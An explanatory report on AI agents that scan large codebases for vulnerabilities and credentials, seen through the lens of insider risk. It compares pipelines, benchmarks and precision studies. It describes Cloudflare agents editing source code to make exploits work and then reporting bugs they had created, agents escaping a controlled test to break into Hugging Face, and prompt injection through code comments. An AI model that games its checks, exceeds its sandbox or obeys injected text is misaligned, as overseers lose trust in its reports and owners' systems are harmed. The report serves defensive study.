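# AI agents that search large codebases for vulnerabilities and secrets, and the insider risk to proprietary software

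## Source code, insiders and AI agents

AI agents can now search the source code of a large software product for exploitable flaws and for passwords that programmers left in the files, and they can explain how the product works. An agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, that uses tools such as file search and code execution in a loop until it completes a task. In each pass through the loop, the agent observes the state of its work, picks an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing the next, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a survey of 100 papers (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

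Software companies run such agents over their own code to find mistakes before attackers do. Anyone else with access to the code can run them too, and the people best placed to get access are insiders, who already work for or with the company.

The size of a codebase, meaning all the source code of a product or company, used to offer some protection against insiders. A codebase can run to millions of lines, and hardly anyone at a large firm has read more than a fraction of it. An engineer might have permission to open every file but understand only the part they work on. AI agents help that engineer make use of more of the code they are allowed to read.

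### Source code and compiled programs

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Java, with meaningful names for each quantity and comments explaining why a step is there. A program called a compiler translates this text into instructions for a processor. Buyers of most commercial desktop software receive only these instructions. A line of source code that adds a late fee when an invoice is overdue becomes a comparison of two numbers and a jump to another address in memory. The compiled program does what the source code specifies, but it lacks the comments and most of the names.

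Customers of online services get even less, because the program runs on the company's own machines and they see only its responses. Open-source projects, by contrast, publish their source code for anyone to read.

Compiling a program hides its design, but skilled people can still take the program apart and work out what it does, which engineers call reverse engineering. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) lists it among the ways an intruder acquires sensitive data. Reverse engineering is harder than reading source code, for agents as well as for people. Nie and colleagues note that an agent working on a compiled program has to make up for missing structure by combining the model's reasoning with established analysis tools. Someone who has the source code can skip that work. They usually also have material that customers never receive, such as the tests, the history of every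 change and the programmers' notes about unfixed problems.

Companies keep source code confidential partly for commercial reasons. It may contain a pricing method or a video compression technique that took years to develop, and a rival who could read it would save most of that time. Another reason is security, because source code shows where a program checks its users' permissions and where those checks are missing. Security engineers have long warned against relying on secrecy for protection, since hiding a flaw does not remove it. Many companies still rely on it, if only by delaying repairs to code that they expect no outsider to read.

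### Two meanings of "secret"

Security engineers and lawyers use the word "secret" differently, which causes confusion in this field. To an engineer, a secret is usually a credential, such as a password, key or token, that grants access to a system. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, uses the word this way when it describes agents logging in to services with "secret keys or tokens". A lawyer is more likely to mean a trade secret, which is information that has value because it is not public and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the word in a sense close to the lawyer's. Its examples of insiders include developers who know "the secrets of the products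 that provide value to the organization".

An AI agent searching a codebase may be looking for software flaws, called vulnerabilities, or for credentials such as access keys. Both give access to running systems. A vulnerability lets someone make a program do what its owner forbids, while a credential lets them log in as an authorized user would. The owner can repair the code or cancel and replace the key, but neither step undoes what an intruder has already done.

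A rival who learns how a company's fraud detection works can use that knowledge without entering the company's systems again, and the company can't cancel it as it could a stolen credential. Trade secrets are also harder to find in code. Many credentials have a recognisable format, so simple software can pick them out. The forty lines that might give a product its edge over competitors have no such format, so finding them requires understanding what the product does and which parts of it are ordinary.

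### How people looked for flaws before agents

Nie and colleagues list manual code review, static analysis and dynamic testing as the traditional ways to find vulnerabilities. Dynamic testing means running the program and observing its behavior, and its best-known form is fuzzing.

The main advantage of manual review is that reviewers know what the program is supposed to do, so they can notice a missing check even when every line present is correct. But skilled reviewers are scarce, and they tire. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security*, the announcement of an AI code-scanning product, describes human researchers facing ever-growing backlogs. Anthropic's *Claude Security* reports that the company's researchers used its models to find more than 500 unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, some of which had survived decades of expert review. Anthropic has a commercial interest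 in that figure, but programmers have long found very old bugs in heavily studied code.

Static analysis applies fixed rules to code without running it. A rule might flag every place where text typed by a user goes straight into a database command. The tool can check an entire codebase every time a programmer changes something, and it applies the rules the same way each time. Its results depend on the quality of those rules, and Anthropic repeats the common criticism that such tools mostly look for known patterns. An online shop's code may let a customer collect a refund and keep the order without containing a single suspicious line, because the mistake lies in how several reasonable steps combine.

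A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or partly random inputs and records which ones make it fail. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so developers can reproduce the problem and confirm that it is real. Fuzzing also works on compiled programs, so outsiders without the source code can use it. But a fuzzer tests only the parts of a program that its inputs reach, and in its basic form it detects only obvious failures such as crashes, so it would miss a bug that shows one customer another customer's invoice.

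Agents draw on all of this. They read code somewhat as a reviewer does, and Nie and colleagues list static analysers and fuzzers among the tools agents can call while reading. Agents can read code both to find vulnerabilities and to learn how a product works. For confidential code, this second ability matters more than their speed. A competitor would learn little about how the product works from a static analyser's warnings or a fuzzer's crashes. Until recently, learning that from the code took a capable engineer weeks.

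### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of an insider threat are based on access and cover more than the disloyal employee the term means in everyday speech. CISA defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or inside knowledge of them. The threat is that this person will use that position, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same two adverbs in its glossary entry for *insider threat*. The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, which has studied the subject since 2001, includes anyone who could use authorised access "either maliciously or unintentionally" in a way that harms the organisation (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021, *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*).

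Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defined an insider as someone who "exploits, or has the intention to exploit" legitimate access. It dropped this requirement after reviewing the literature and finding that most definitions concerned access and did not mention malice. NPSA now counts everyone with access as an insider, and defines an insider threat as an insider who intends to cause harm or is likely to.

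Defining insiders by their access rather than by malice changes what a company has to watch. It has to ask what each account can reach and what would happen if someone misused it, however trustworthy the holder, rather than try to pick out bad employees. A developer who can download the whole codebase is therefore a risk to manage from the first day, even if nobody suspects them of anything.

Practitioners commonly sort insiders into malicious, negligent and compromised, as the security firm Evolve Security does in its *Insider Threat* entry. A malicious insider means to do harm or to profit, like an engineer who copies a product's source code before joining a rival. A negligent one might paste confidential code into an outside service to get help with a bug. A compromised insider may have done nothing wrong, since an outsider has taken over their account and acts with its permissions. CISA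 separates negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, from accidents, and adds collusion with outsiders and threats from contractors and suppliers.

The definitions are firmer than the evidence on how often each kind occurs. Gardner and colleagues draw on a collection of more than 3,000 incidents, in which theft of intellectual property is one of the main types. Every case ended with a conviction or a finding of liability, and careless employees seldom end up in court, so the collection probably underrepresents accidents. It also dates from before companies gave AI agents accounts.

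### Why an agent with an account fits

An agent that works on a company's code needs permission to read it, which it gets through its own account or by using the account of the employee who started it. It then has authorised access and the capacity to do harm with it, which are the main elements of the insider definitions.

The CISA, NIST and CERT definitions of an insider do not fit AI agents as neatly as *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) suggests. *AI Insider Threat*, written for GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, argues that agents qualify under all three definitions as they stand. But CISA defines an insider as a "person" and CERT as an "individual". Two of the three definitions in NIST's *insider* entry also require a person. The other refers to an "entity", which could well be software, but it covers only an entity that uses its access in a way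 its owner did not approve. The best textual support for counting agents as insiders is in Shirey's 2007 glossary, which defines an insider as a user, "usually a person", operating from inside a system's security perimeter, and allows that a user may be an automated process.

McDaniel's conclusion still holds despite the objection, because the drafters wrote "person" at a time when hardly anything else could hold an account and exercise judgment in using it. CISA has since applied the term to agents, in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance it co-authored. The guidance warns that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat", using the agent's legitimate access to take data out while the agent appears to work normally.

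All three groups of insider have a counterpart among agents. A malicious employee can tell an agent what to look for. In a subtler case from the guidance, an agent that installs software updates has wide permissions. A user without those permissions asks it to install a patch and also delete the firewall's logs, and the agent does both. Carelessness can mean that the people who set up an agent give it more access than its task needs, or that the agent may reach its goal in a way nobody intended. An outsider can compromise an agent by stealing its credentials, as with a human account, or through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it in order to change what it does. Comments and borrowed components provide many places in a codebase to put such text.

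Agents also blur the boundary that the definitions assume around what an insider may access. McDaniel points out that an agent's official permissions cover only part of what it can access, since it can also use any key it finds in a configuration file or a log. A search for credentials can thus give the agent more access. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when an agent acts under a trusted identity, the resulting logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

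Most large companies seem to have accepted the wider meaning. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the security firm Trellix of 600 heads of security at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 78% count AI agents and other machine identities as part of insider risk. Respondents whose companies had experienced an insider incident attributed, on average, 43% of incidents to carelessness, 29% to deliberate abuse and 28% to AI or other autonomous systems. The last figure needs some caution because Trellix sells security products and its category includes much more than language-model agents. The two serious cases that Pogorelec describes also involved agents from outside the organisations, not insiders in the strict sense. In one, an agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal without authorisation. In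 the other, agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

### One ability, many readers

When announcing its own scanner, Anthropic acknowledged that the capabilities that help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities "could help attackers exploit them". Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code* reports that Anthropic compares language models to fuzzers, which raised fears when they first came into wide use and did help attackers find flaws faster, but are now a standard part of defence. Anthropic expects language models to follow the same course "eventually", after a period in which attackers could have the advantage.

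The comparison holds for vulnerabilities, which a company can find first and repair, but much less for trade secrets. After a company has used an agent to fix every flaw in its product, its codebase is still full of valuable methods. An agent can explain those methods to a new employee, and just as easily to anyone else who can read the code, including an employee who is about to leave.

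## How an agent works through a large codebase

An AI agent cannot read a large product's code all at once, whether a security team or a departing employee runs it. A language model reads text as tokens, which are short runs of characters, and the number it can hold at a time is limited by its context window. Tellier and Vincent (2026), in *The Augmented Auditor*, estimate that a window of one million tokens holds about 3.5 megabytes of raw code. At an average of 35 characters a line, that is 100,000 lines, so a product of a million lines would fill the window ten times over. The window must also hold the agent's own reasoning and the output of its tools.

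In practice, agents run into trouble well before that point. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes searches of more than fifty of the company's own repositories with several models. Cloudflare's unmeasured impression is that one agent session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers "maybe a tenth of a percent" of what an attacker might target before the window is full. The agent's software then compresses older material to make room, which can erase earlier findings. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), also from Cloudflare, reports that the company kept each agent's use of its window below 25% because of this problem.

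Models use long inputs unevenly, which limits how much a larger window would help. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads a value from an untrusted source on line 10 and cleans it on line 500. A model with both lines in its window can miss the cleaning and report a flaw that isn't there. Cutting the code into chunks creates a different problem, because the two lines can fall in separate chunks. A model that sees only the first chunk finds dangerous data that nothing cleans, while one that sees only the second can't determine where the data came from.

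Security teams deal with these limits by building a harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results. Building a good harness depends largely on giving each agent a small amount of closely related code. *VulnAgent-R2* (Meng, Wu and Wang, 2026) allows 8,000 tokens for each region of code under review, or about 800 lines at ten tokens a line. The system fills this space with related material from across the repository, such as the functions that call the code, its tests and past repairs. With larger allowances, it caught slightly more flaws but took longer.

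### Mandiant's pipeline, stage by stage

*Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, is one of the fuller published descriptions of a working harness. It covers Mandiant's Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH), which the firm's consultants had used for ten months on clients' products and, in one investigation, on code that intruders had stolen. Ordinary program code runs the stages in a fixed order, finishing each before the next begins, and language models do the work within them. This section illustrates the process with an invented online shop whose customers can download their old invoices by number.

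AVDH begins by building a threat model, a description of what the software does, which parts of it outsiders can reach and how they might attack it. It works from the source code and whatever else the client can supply, such as architecture documents and lists of components. An Explorer agent identifies the kind of software, marks directories to skip, such as test directories, and sends specialist agents to study logins, permissions and request routing. Another agent combines their reports into a written threat model and a diagram. For the shop, the threat model might record that anyone can open an account, that invoices are private and that only staff may use the administration pages. A consultant must check the threat model before the analysis continues.

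A mistake at this stage affects all later stages. If the Explorer skips a directory that customers' requests reach, for example, no later agent will look there. Czarniak warns that company documents are often out of date, and that a model may infer from an old diagram that a protection still exists when it doesn't. The code may also contain a prompt injection, such as a comment telling agents to ignore vulnerabilities, so Czarniak advises companies to treat even their own code as untrusted input. This opening stage may be the most useful one for someone who wants to learn how a product works, because it maps the product's components and their purposes.

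Discovery agents then read every remaining file in parallel, using Gemini Flash Lite, a small model that can process code in bulk. They list the program's entry points, where data enters from outside, and the inputs that users control at each one. The shop's list would include the web address that serves invoices and the invoice number that the customer supplies. An entry point missing from this list gets no further analysis. Mandiant gives its agents notes on how common languages and frameworks define entry points. These notes should help more with a popular web framework than with one that a company wrote for itself.

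Each selected entry point goes to its own Enrichment agent, which gathers the relevant code. In the shop, the login check may be in one file, the rules about staff pages in another, and the function that fetches the invoice several calls further on. The agent passes this code on and decides whether to have the entry point's access controls checked, its data flow checked, or both. If it stops following calls too early, it may leave out the check that makes the code safe or the step that makes it dangerous. Such gaps are common in agent systems. Meng and colleagues examined 260 errors made by their own system and traced 24% to missing assumptions about how the program is built or run, and another 22% to behavior in helper functions that isn't obvious.

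AVDH starts looking for flaws only at this stage. Its Access Control agent looks for permission checks that programmers forgot or applied to the wrong identity. In the shop, it might flag code that appears to check that a customer has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. The Data Flow Analysis agent follows the invoice number through function calls, cleaning steps and databases to see whether it reaches a function where it could do harm, such as one that runs database commands.

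At this stage, Mandiant asks the model for many hypotheses and little self-checking. The consultant sets a confidence filter to keep the number manageable. A loose filter leaves too much work for later stages, but tightening it risks discarding real flaws along with the weak guesses. The model's stated confidence is a poor guide in any case. Cloudflare found that models asked to look for bugs report some whether or not the code contains any, and that findings hedged with words like "possibly" far outnumber the solid ones.

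Several Validation agents then assess each hypothesis. Mandiant runs them at a high temperature, which makes their output more varied, so that they explore different lines of reasoning. In the shop's case, one of them might look for an ownership check in the code that talks to the database. A Validation Synthesis agent reads their reasons and verdicts, then confirms the hypothesis, treats it as disproven if the validators found strong evidence against it, or rejects it if it doesn't fit the threat model or isn't a vulnerability.

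Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that Mandiant built AVDH to deal with findings that look plausible but prove wrong when checked. InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026) reports that Google built Mantis, a harness whose code it has released publicly, for the same reason.

Validators that all run on one model are less independent than they seem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 18 of 30 agents on the same model chose an identical name for their working copy of the code. In another experiment, Anthropic divided the facts of a decision among four agents so that the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. With most of the models, groups voted for the right option in only 17% to 36% of trials, though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always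 right. The task did not involve code, but a validator would be in a similar position if it were the only one to notice the cleaning step on line 500. AVDH's Synthesis agent may reduce this danger by weighing the validators' reasons as well as their verdicts. Cloudflare goes further by using one model to find flaws and a completely different one to judge them.

After the harness merges duplicates and ranks the confirmed findings by risk, a human consultant tries to reproduce each one with a real attack. For the shop, that would mean logging in as one test customer and requesting another's invoice. If the attack fails, for instance because of a safeguard that the agents couldn't see in the source code, the consultant discards the finding. A failed attack is weak evidence that the code is safe, though, since the consultant may have got the attack wrong. This stage needs skilled people and a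 working copy of the system. Czarniak notes that models can generate findings far faster than engineers can check them.

Validation and human review can remove false findings, but neither finds a flaw that the agents never flagged. To reduce such misses, Mandiant adds its consultants' knowledge to the pipeline as rules about particular languages, frameworks and types of vulnerability. It measures the results on codebases written for the purpose, with planted flaws that consultants have confirmed by hand, because models may have memorised the answers to public test sets. This is a sensible precaution, but the tests can only measure misses among the kinds of flaw that the consultants thought to plant.

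### Other ways to divide the work

Anthropic gave its agents far less direction, and used hardly any stages, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially restricted to selected partners because of its hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting the program and its source code in a container, an isolated software environment, with no internet connection. They then asked an agent, in a single paragraph, to find a vulnerability and let it work without intervening. Typically the agent reads code until it suspects a vulnerability, runs the program to test the suspicion, and repeats this as needed. It then either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with a working demonstration.

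To spread the agents out, the researchers first had the model score every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would score 1, and one that handles logins or interprets raw data from the internet might score 5. Each agent concentrated on a different file, and the highest-scoring files went first. At the end, another agent read each bug report and filtered out real bugs that were too obscure to matter.

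Running this setup many times makes up for much of the missing structure. The researchers ran it about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD alone. Scoring each file separately is probably a weakness, because a flaw caused by how several unremarkable files work together could start well down the list.

Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, take nearly the opposite approach and discard most of the code before a language model reads any of it. OpenAnt, the open-source tool they built at the security company Knostic, first uses conventional software to extract every function (a named block of code that does a particular job) and record which functions call which. It then identifies the functions that accept outside input, follows the calls from there and drops whatever it can't reach. It packages each remaining function with the functions it calls, normally three levels deep, as a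 unit for analysis. This avoids some of the damage from chunking, because a cleaning step in a called function stays with the code that relies on it.

OpenAnt uses a model only after this filtering. The model sorts the units by whether outsiders could exploit them, examines the exposed ones for flaws, and then rechecks each result by simulating an attacker with only a web browser and no special privileges. OpenAnt then generates a test for each remaining flaw and runs it in a container. Across eight open-source projects, the reachability filter reduced 64,132 functions to 2,281, and sorting by exposure reduced those to 586. The attacker simulation left 190 suspected vulnerabilities, of which automatic tests reproduced 144.

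Reading a million-line product once takes about 10 million tokens, assuming ten tokens a line. Korda and Evron report that early filtering reduced the code to examine in OpenSSL, an encryption library, by 97%. The same reduction would leave 30,000 lines of the product, or about 300,000 tokens, which fits in a single million-token context window.

The real saving is smaller. The 97% reduction is in the number of functions, not lines (OpenSSL went from 15,232 functions to 390), and the remaining functions may be longer than average. Each unit also includes copies of the functions it calls, so the model may read a frequently called helper function many times. The reduction also varies by project. It was only 83% for the document manager paperless-ngx, which would leave 1.7 million tokens on the same assumptions, and more than 99% for the web framework Rails.

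OpenAnt's filter assumes a remote attacker, so it tends to drop flaws in internal tools that only an employee could use. A company worried about insiders would need to change that assumption. Someone searching the code for the company's methods would need a different filter, because a program that calculates risk scores overnight may be valuable even if it never handles outside input. The filter also recognises entry points partly by the conventions of known frameworks, so it could miss entry points in a framework the company built itself.

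Both AVDH and OpenAnt determine in advance where each agent will look. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which the agents chose where to look. It gave 45 agents identical instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that it assigned to particular sections of the code.

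With Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per vulnerability. Much of the difference came from where the agents looked, since roughly half of the 266 lay outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. The coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. The model also mattered a great deal, as coordinating agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities.

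Practitioners disagree about how much structure agents need. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, doubts that agents should follow the human review process as closely as AVDH makes them, because they can read more code and try stranger ideas than a person would. Tellier and Vincent favour more structure. They use CodeQL, a static analysis tool that turns a codebase into a searchable database, to pick out suspicious paths through the code, and their model reads only those paths. They warn that an agent without clear instructions explores in every direction. Cloudflare also gives its agents narrow tasks, but when it connected a static analyser to its harness, the agents that hunt for flaws never used it in a month and instead read the code and ran it.

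These designs ran on different code and mostly with different models, so their results can't show which is best. Repetition seems to help with any of them. Cloudflare found that a single run of its early, simpler setup caught only about half the bugs that several runs did. In Anthropic's experiment, the coordinating agents and the independent agents mostly found different flaws.

### Where a test gives a clear answer

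Every harness eventually has to check whether a suspected flaw is real. This is easiest with memory errors in languages such as C and C++, where a faulty program can write data outside the space reserved for it. A checking tool such as AddressSanitizer detects this when it happens and stops the program. The agent can write an input, run the program on it, and adjust the input if the tool reports no error. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model had found this way, and all of them were real.

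Cloudflare saw more false positives in projects written in C and C++ than in those written in languages that prevent memory errors, which seems to conflict with the previous observation. The two are probably compatible, because code that handles memory directly gives an agent more possible bugs to flag, and the crash test then filters out the false ones.

Other flaws leave no such trace. Suppose the online shop has regional managers, and an agent discovers that one can open another region's invoices. The program runs normally when this happens. Whether this access is a vulnerability depends on what the company meant managers to see. The company may never have written that down, and the source code shows only what the program does, which may differ from what the company intended.

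Czarniak argues that such cases dominate in business software, and that agents handle them badly. If an attack has no clear effect, the agent can't tell whether the flaw doesn't exist or the attack was badly made. Giving the agent access to the company's internal wiki may supply some of the missing rules, but also some that the company dropped years ago.

OpenAnt's results suggest that this division between crashes and business rules is a little too sharp. Its automatic tests reproduced 21 of 29 cases of missing authorisation (72%), close to its overall rate of 76%. An agent can guess that one customer shouldn't be able to read another's files without knowing the company's rules. It has more difficulty when those rules differ from what an outsider would assume. OpenAnt's figures provide little evidence about these harder cases, because the 29 had already passed several rounds of filtering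 and the tool doesn't try to find complex logic errors that span several components.

Even a clear test result can be misleading. Czarniak describes how a malformed test may crash an unrelated background process, which the agent then mistakes for success. Cloudflare caught agents editing the source code to make their exploits work, then reporting the bugs they had created. Other agents wrote tests that proved something true by definition, such as that a function for running commands runs commands. OpenAnt is exposed to a milder form of this problem because the same model writes both the test and the environment it runs in.

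Cloudflare now requires an agent to state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses before it can report anything. The test must run against the unaltered code, and a conventional program confirms that the files named in the report exist. A validator, which can't submit findings itself, then tries to disprove the remaining findings. About 12,000 of 20,799 candidates have passed these checks.

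Agents also often produce attacks that work but don't matter, because the product never runs the targeted code or because the attack requires administrator rights and gains the attacker nothing further. Czarniak recommends that a harness discard any finding whose test fails and send the rest to an engineer, who decides whether they pose a real risk. The harness should also limit attempts, because an agent can keep rewriting a failing test indefinitely.

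All of this assumes the agent can build and run the program, which is often difficult. In Meng and colleagues' system, 26% of the cases that needed a test produced no result, most often because part of the build configuration or a required component was missing. Korda and Evron got no clear answer for 13% of their candidates, and another 4% ended in errors.

Cloudflare's agents can add things they lack, such as a particular operating system or a set of configuration files, to a "wishlist" that staff can act on. The agents have written to this list 25,472 times across 128 repositories. An outsider with only the source code would have to reconstruct many of these things, whereas an employee may already have a machine that builds the product. The employee may also know unwritten rules that the agent lacks, such as which managers are supposed to see which invoices.

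## What agents find and how often they are wrong

Researchers judge how well an agent searches code by its recall, the share of a program's flaws that it finds, and its precision, the share of its findings that prove real. Precision is easier to measure, because someone can check each finding. Measuring recall requires a complete list of a program's flaws, which nobody has for real software. Researchers therefore test agents on flaws that developers have repaired, or count what agents find in current software without knowing what the agents missed.

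### CyberGym and the reproduction of known flaws

CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2025, is the best-known benchmark built on old flaws. It contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before it was fixed, and has to make the program crash. The crash counts only if the same attack fails on the fixed version, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an assessment of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. This rule is meant to exclude crashes unrelated to the described flaw.

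A CyberGym score measures how well an agent reproduces a flaw that someone else discovered. The agent gets help from a description of the flaw, which it would not have when searching a codebase for unknown flaws.

Scores have risen quickly. In the first results, from 2025, the best pairing of model and harness reproduced 11.9% of the flaws, and some models managed about 2% or less. Anthropic later published scores of 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) cites a score of 84.5% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. All these percentages measure the same reproduction task. The Berkeley researchers also discovered 15 zero-days, flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, but these don't count towards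 any of the percentages.

Small differences between the top scores mean little. Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 at 74%, not 66.6%, following a note that Anthropic published with a later model. That revision is about five times the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Epoch AI also considers the benchmark essentially saturated, so scores have little room to rise. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and the instructions don't say clearly that the agent must trigger that particular flaw. Anthropic found that leading models crash the program in at least 95% of tasks if any crash counts. In some of the recorded failures, the agent may therefore have triggered a different flaw, which would be a success in a real search.

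CyberGym results also call for caution because the benchmark's flaws and their repairs are public, so a model may have read the answers during training. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Claude Code on flaws that became public after the model's release. It found all the known flaws in 40 JavaScript applications, but these averaged only 37,000 lines, few enough to fit in a single large context window.

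This test was meant to evaluate a defence that rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but misleads an agent. Claude Code's detection rate fell to 45% on the rewritten applications. In one example, the added code removed characters from an input and later put them back, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrongly concluded that the input was safe. Agents seem to rely a good deal on what code appears to do.

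### Searching whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, first released in January 2026 and since revised) tested agents on a task closer to a real search. It compared two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with four conventional static analysers and five specialised tools that build a language model into a fixed analysis procedure. Each tool searched for particular types of flaw, such as memory leaks or places where an attacker can inject commands. The agents had no internet access.

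The researchers measured recall on 265 known flaws. They also measured how often the tools raise false alarms by running them on 24 current open-source projects or parts of projects, from 1,715 lines to about six million. The table compares the two agents with the static analyser CodeQL.

| Tool | Known C/C++ flaws found (of 110) | Known Java flaws found (of 155) | Warnings on current projects | False warnings |
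|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 | 99 | 44 | 9 (20%) |
| Claude Code | 65 | 127 | 131 | 103 (79%) |
| CodeQL | 15 | 22 | 6,874 | 85% of a sample of 829 |

The agents found far more of the known flaws than CodeQL did and raised only a small fraction as many warnings. They also beat most of the specialised tools. RepoAudit, which runs several language-model agents through a set procedure, found only 2 of the 110 flaws in C and C++ code when it used GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 with the same model. This supports practitioners who think too much structure holds agents back, although RepoAudit is more rigid than a harness like Mandiant's.

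When the agents missed a flaw in C or C++ code, it was usually because they never examined the right place. Li and colleagues attribute 40 of Codex's 44 misses and 40 of Claude Code's 45 to functions whose role the agent didn't recognise or calls it didn't inspect. In one case, a file of more than 17,000 lines allocated memory through a project-specific function, which both agents overlooked when they searched the file for likely function names. The flaws that the agents missed tended to be in larger files.

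The researchers then gave the agents a list of each project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory. Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. This matters for confidential code because a large company's codebase is full of functions that its own programmers wrote and no public model has seen. An outsider's agent would have to work out what those functions do, while an employee who knows the code could tell the agent.

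On the older code with known flaws, only 32% of the agents' warnings about C and C++ matched a known flaw. The researchers counted the other warnings in the affected files as false, though some may have pointed to real flaws that nobody had reported. The current projects provide better evidence about false alarms because the researchers judged each warning on its merits. The code in 21 of the 24 projects was also newer than the reported end of both models' training data.

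However, Codex did most of the judging, including of its own warnings. The researchers checked 621 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 94% of them. They sampled up to five real and five false warnings per tool and project, which should have covered nearly all of the 44 that Codex had raised. Bias towards its own warnings therefore probably explains little of the gap between the two agents. The gap is more likely due to effort, since Codex used its tools about 32 times per warning and Claude Code about 21 times. Claude Code also often reported suspicious code before it had fully checked how data reached it.

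Codex may have reported few warnings because it was careful or because it missed more flaws. The test can't show which, because nobody knows how many flaws the 24 projects contain. Of the known Java flaws, Claude Code found 28 more than Codex did.

In 42% of its false warnings, Claude Code misinterpreted what a piece of code does, for example by treating a harmless operation as dangerous. In another 19%, it didn't follow the code far enough across functions or files. For instance, it reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function could stop early without releasing memory, but the function that called it released the memory. It overlooked safeguards in a further 18%, and 15% involved sequences of steps that the program could never carry out. Li and colleagues describe such a case in the text editor Vim, which has two functions with the same name for different operating systems.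 A model reported a bug that could occur only if one run of the program used both.

### A review of the published record

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review from NIST and two universities, reaches a much more favourable conclusion. It drew on a collection of 53,057 academic papers, company reports, news stories and accounts by software maintainers. The reviewers rated how independently AI systems worked at each task and how often their results held up. They conclude that by November 2026 agents could find and confirm vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention and with about the precision of an expert, even when using models that anyone can download.

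The share of reports that prove genuine varies widely. In August 2025, 97% of the findings from an agentic system for Android apps were confirmed. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. In October 2026, 94.5% of the reports on a production codebase from a harness using the downloadable model DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true. Programs that pay for bug reports judged 72% of 886 reports from the XBOW agent to be genuine. Only about 5% of the reports that the curl project received in 2025 were genuine, partly because people forwarded whatever a chatbot told them.

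Such figures can differ widely even for a single tool, as they do for RepoAudit. Lbath and colleagues cite its record from May 2025, when maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it reported. When Li and colleagues ran RepoAudit on current C and C++ projects, more than 90% of its warnings were false. Both figures can be right, because the 94% describes bugs that reached maintainers, while Li and colleagues counted every warning from an unfamiliar set of projects. People who report bugs to maintainers have good reason to remove the doubtful ones first. Published precision therefore often reflects both the agent and the checking that followed, and a company that runs the same agent without that checking should expect lower precision.

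The review rates systems by precision alone, because nobody can count the flaws they missed in real software. AI agents did most of the reading and scoring for the review. When two of the reviewers first scored 16 categories themselves, they agreed with the agents on the level of independence in only ten. After the reviewers clarified the rules and the agents rescored everything, they agreed on 15. The review treats benchmark scores like CyberGym's only as supporting evidence, since they come from prepared targets and don't show how much work a person would still have to do.

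Lbath and colleagues also looked for the effects in public records. The CVE list, the main public list of known vulnerabilities, gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 entries in each quarter list an AI system as the finder. Most entries list no tool, so the true share could be much higher, and the records aren't enough to determine how much of the increase is due to AI.

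Entries from companies and projects reporting flaws in their own software rose 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for entries from outside researchers and bug bounty programs. The reviewers take this as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI searches so far. Access to the source code is a plausible reason, though some large companies also had early access to the strongest models.

### Project Glasswing's counts

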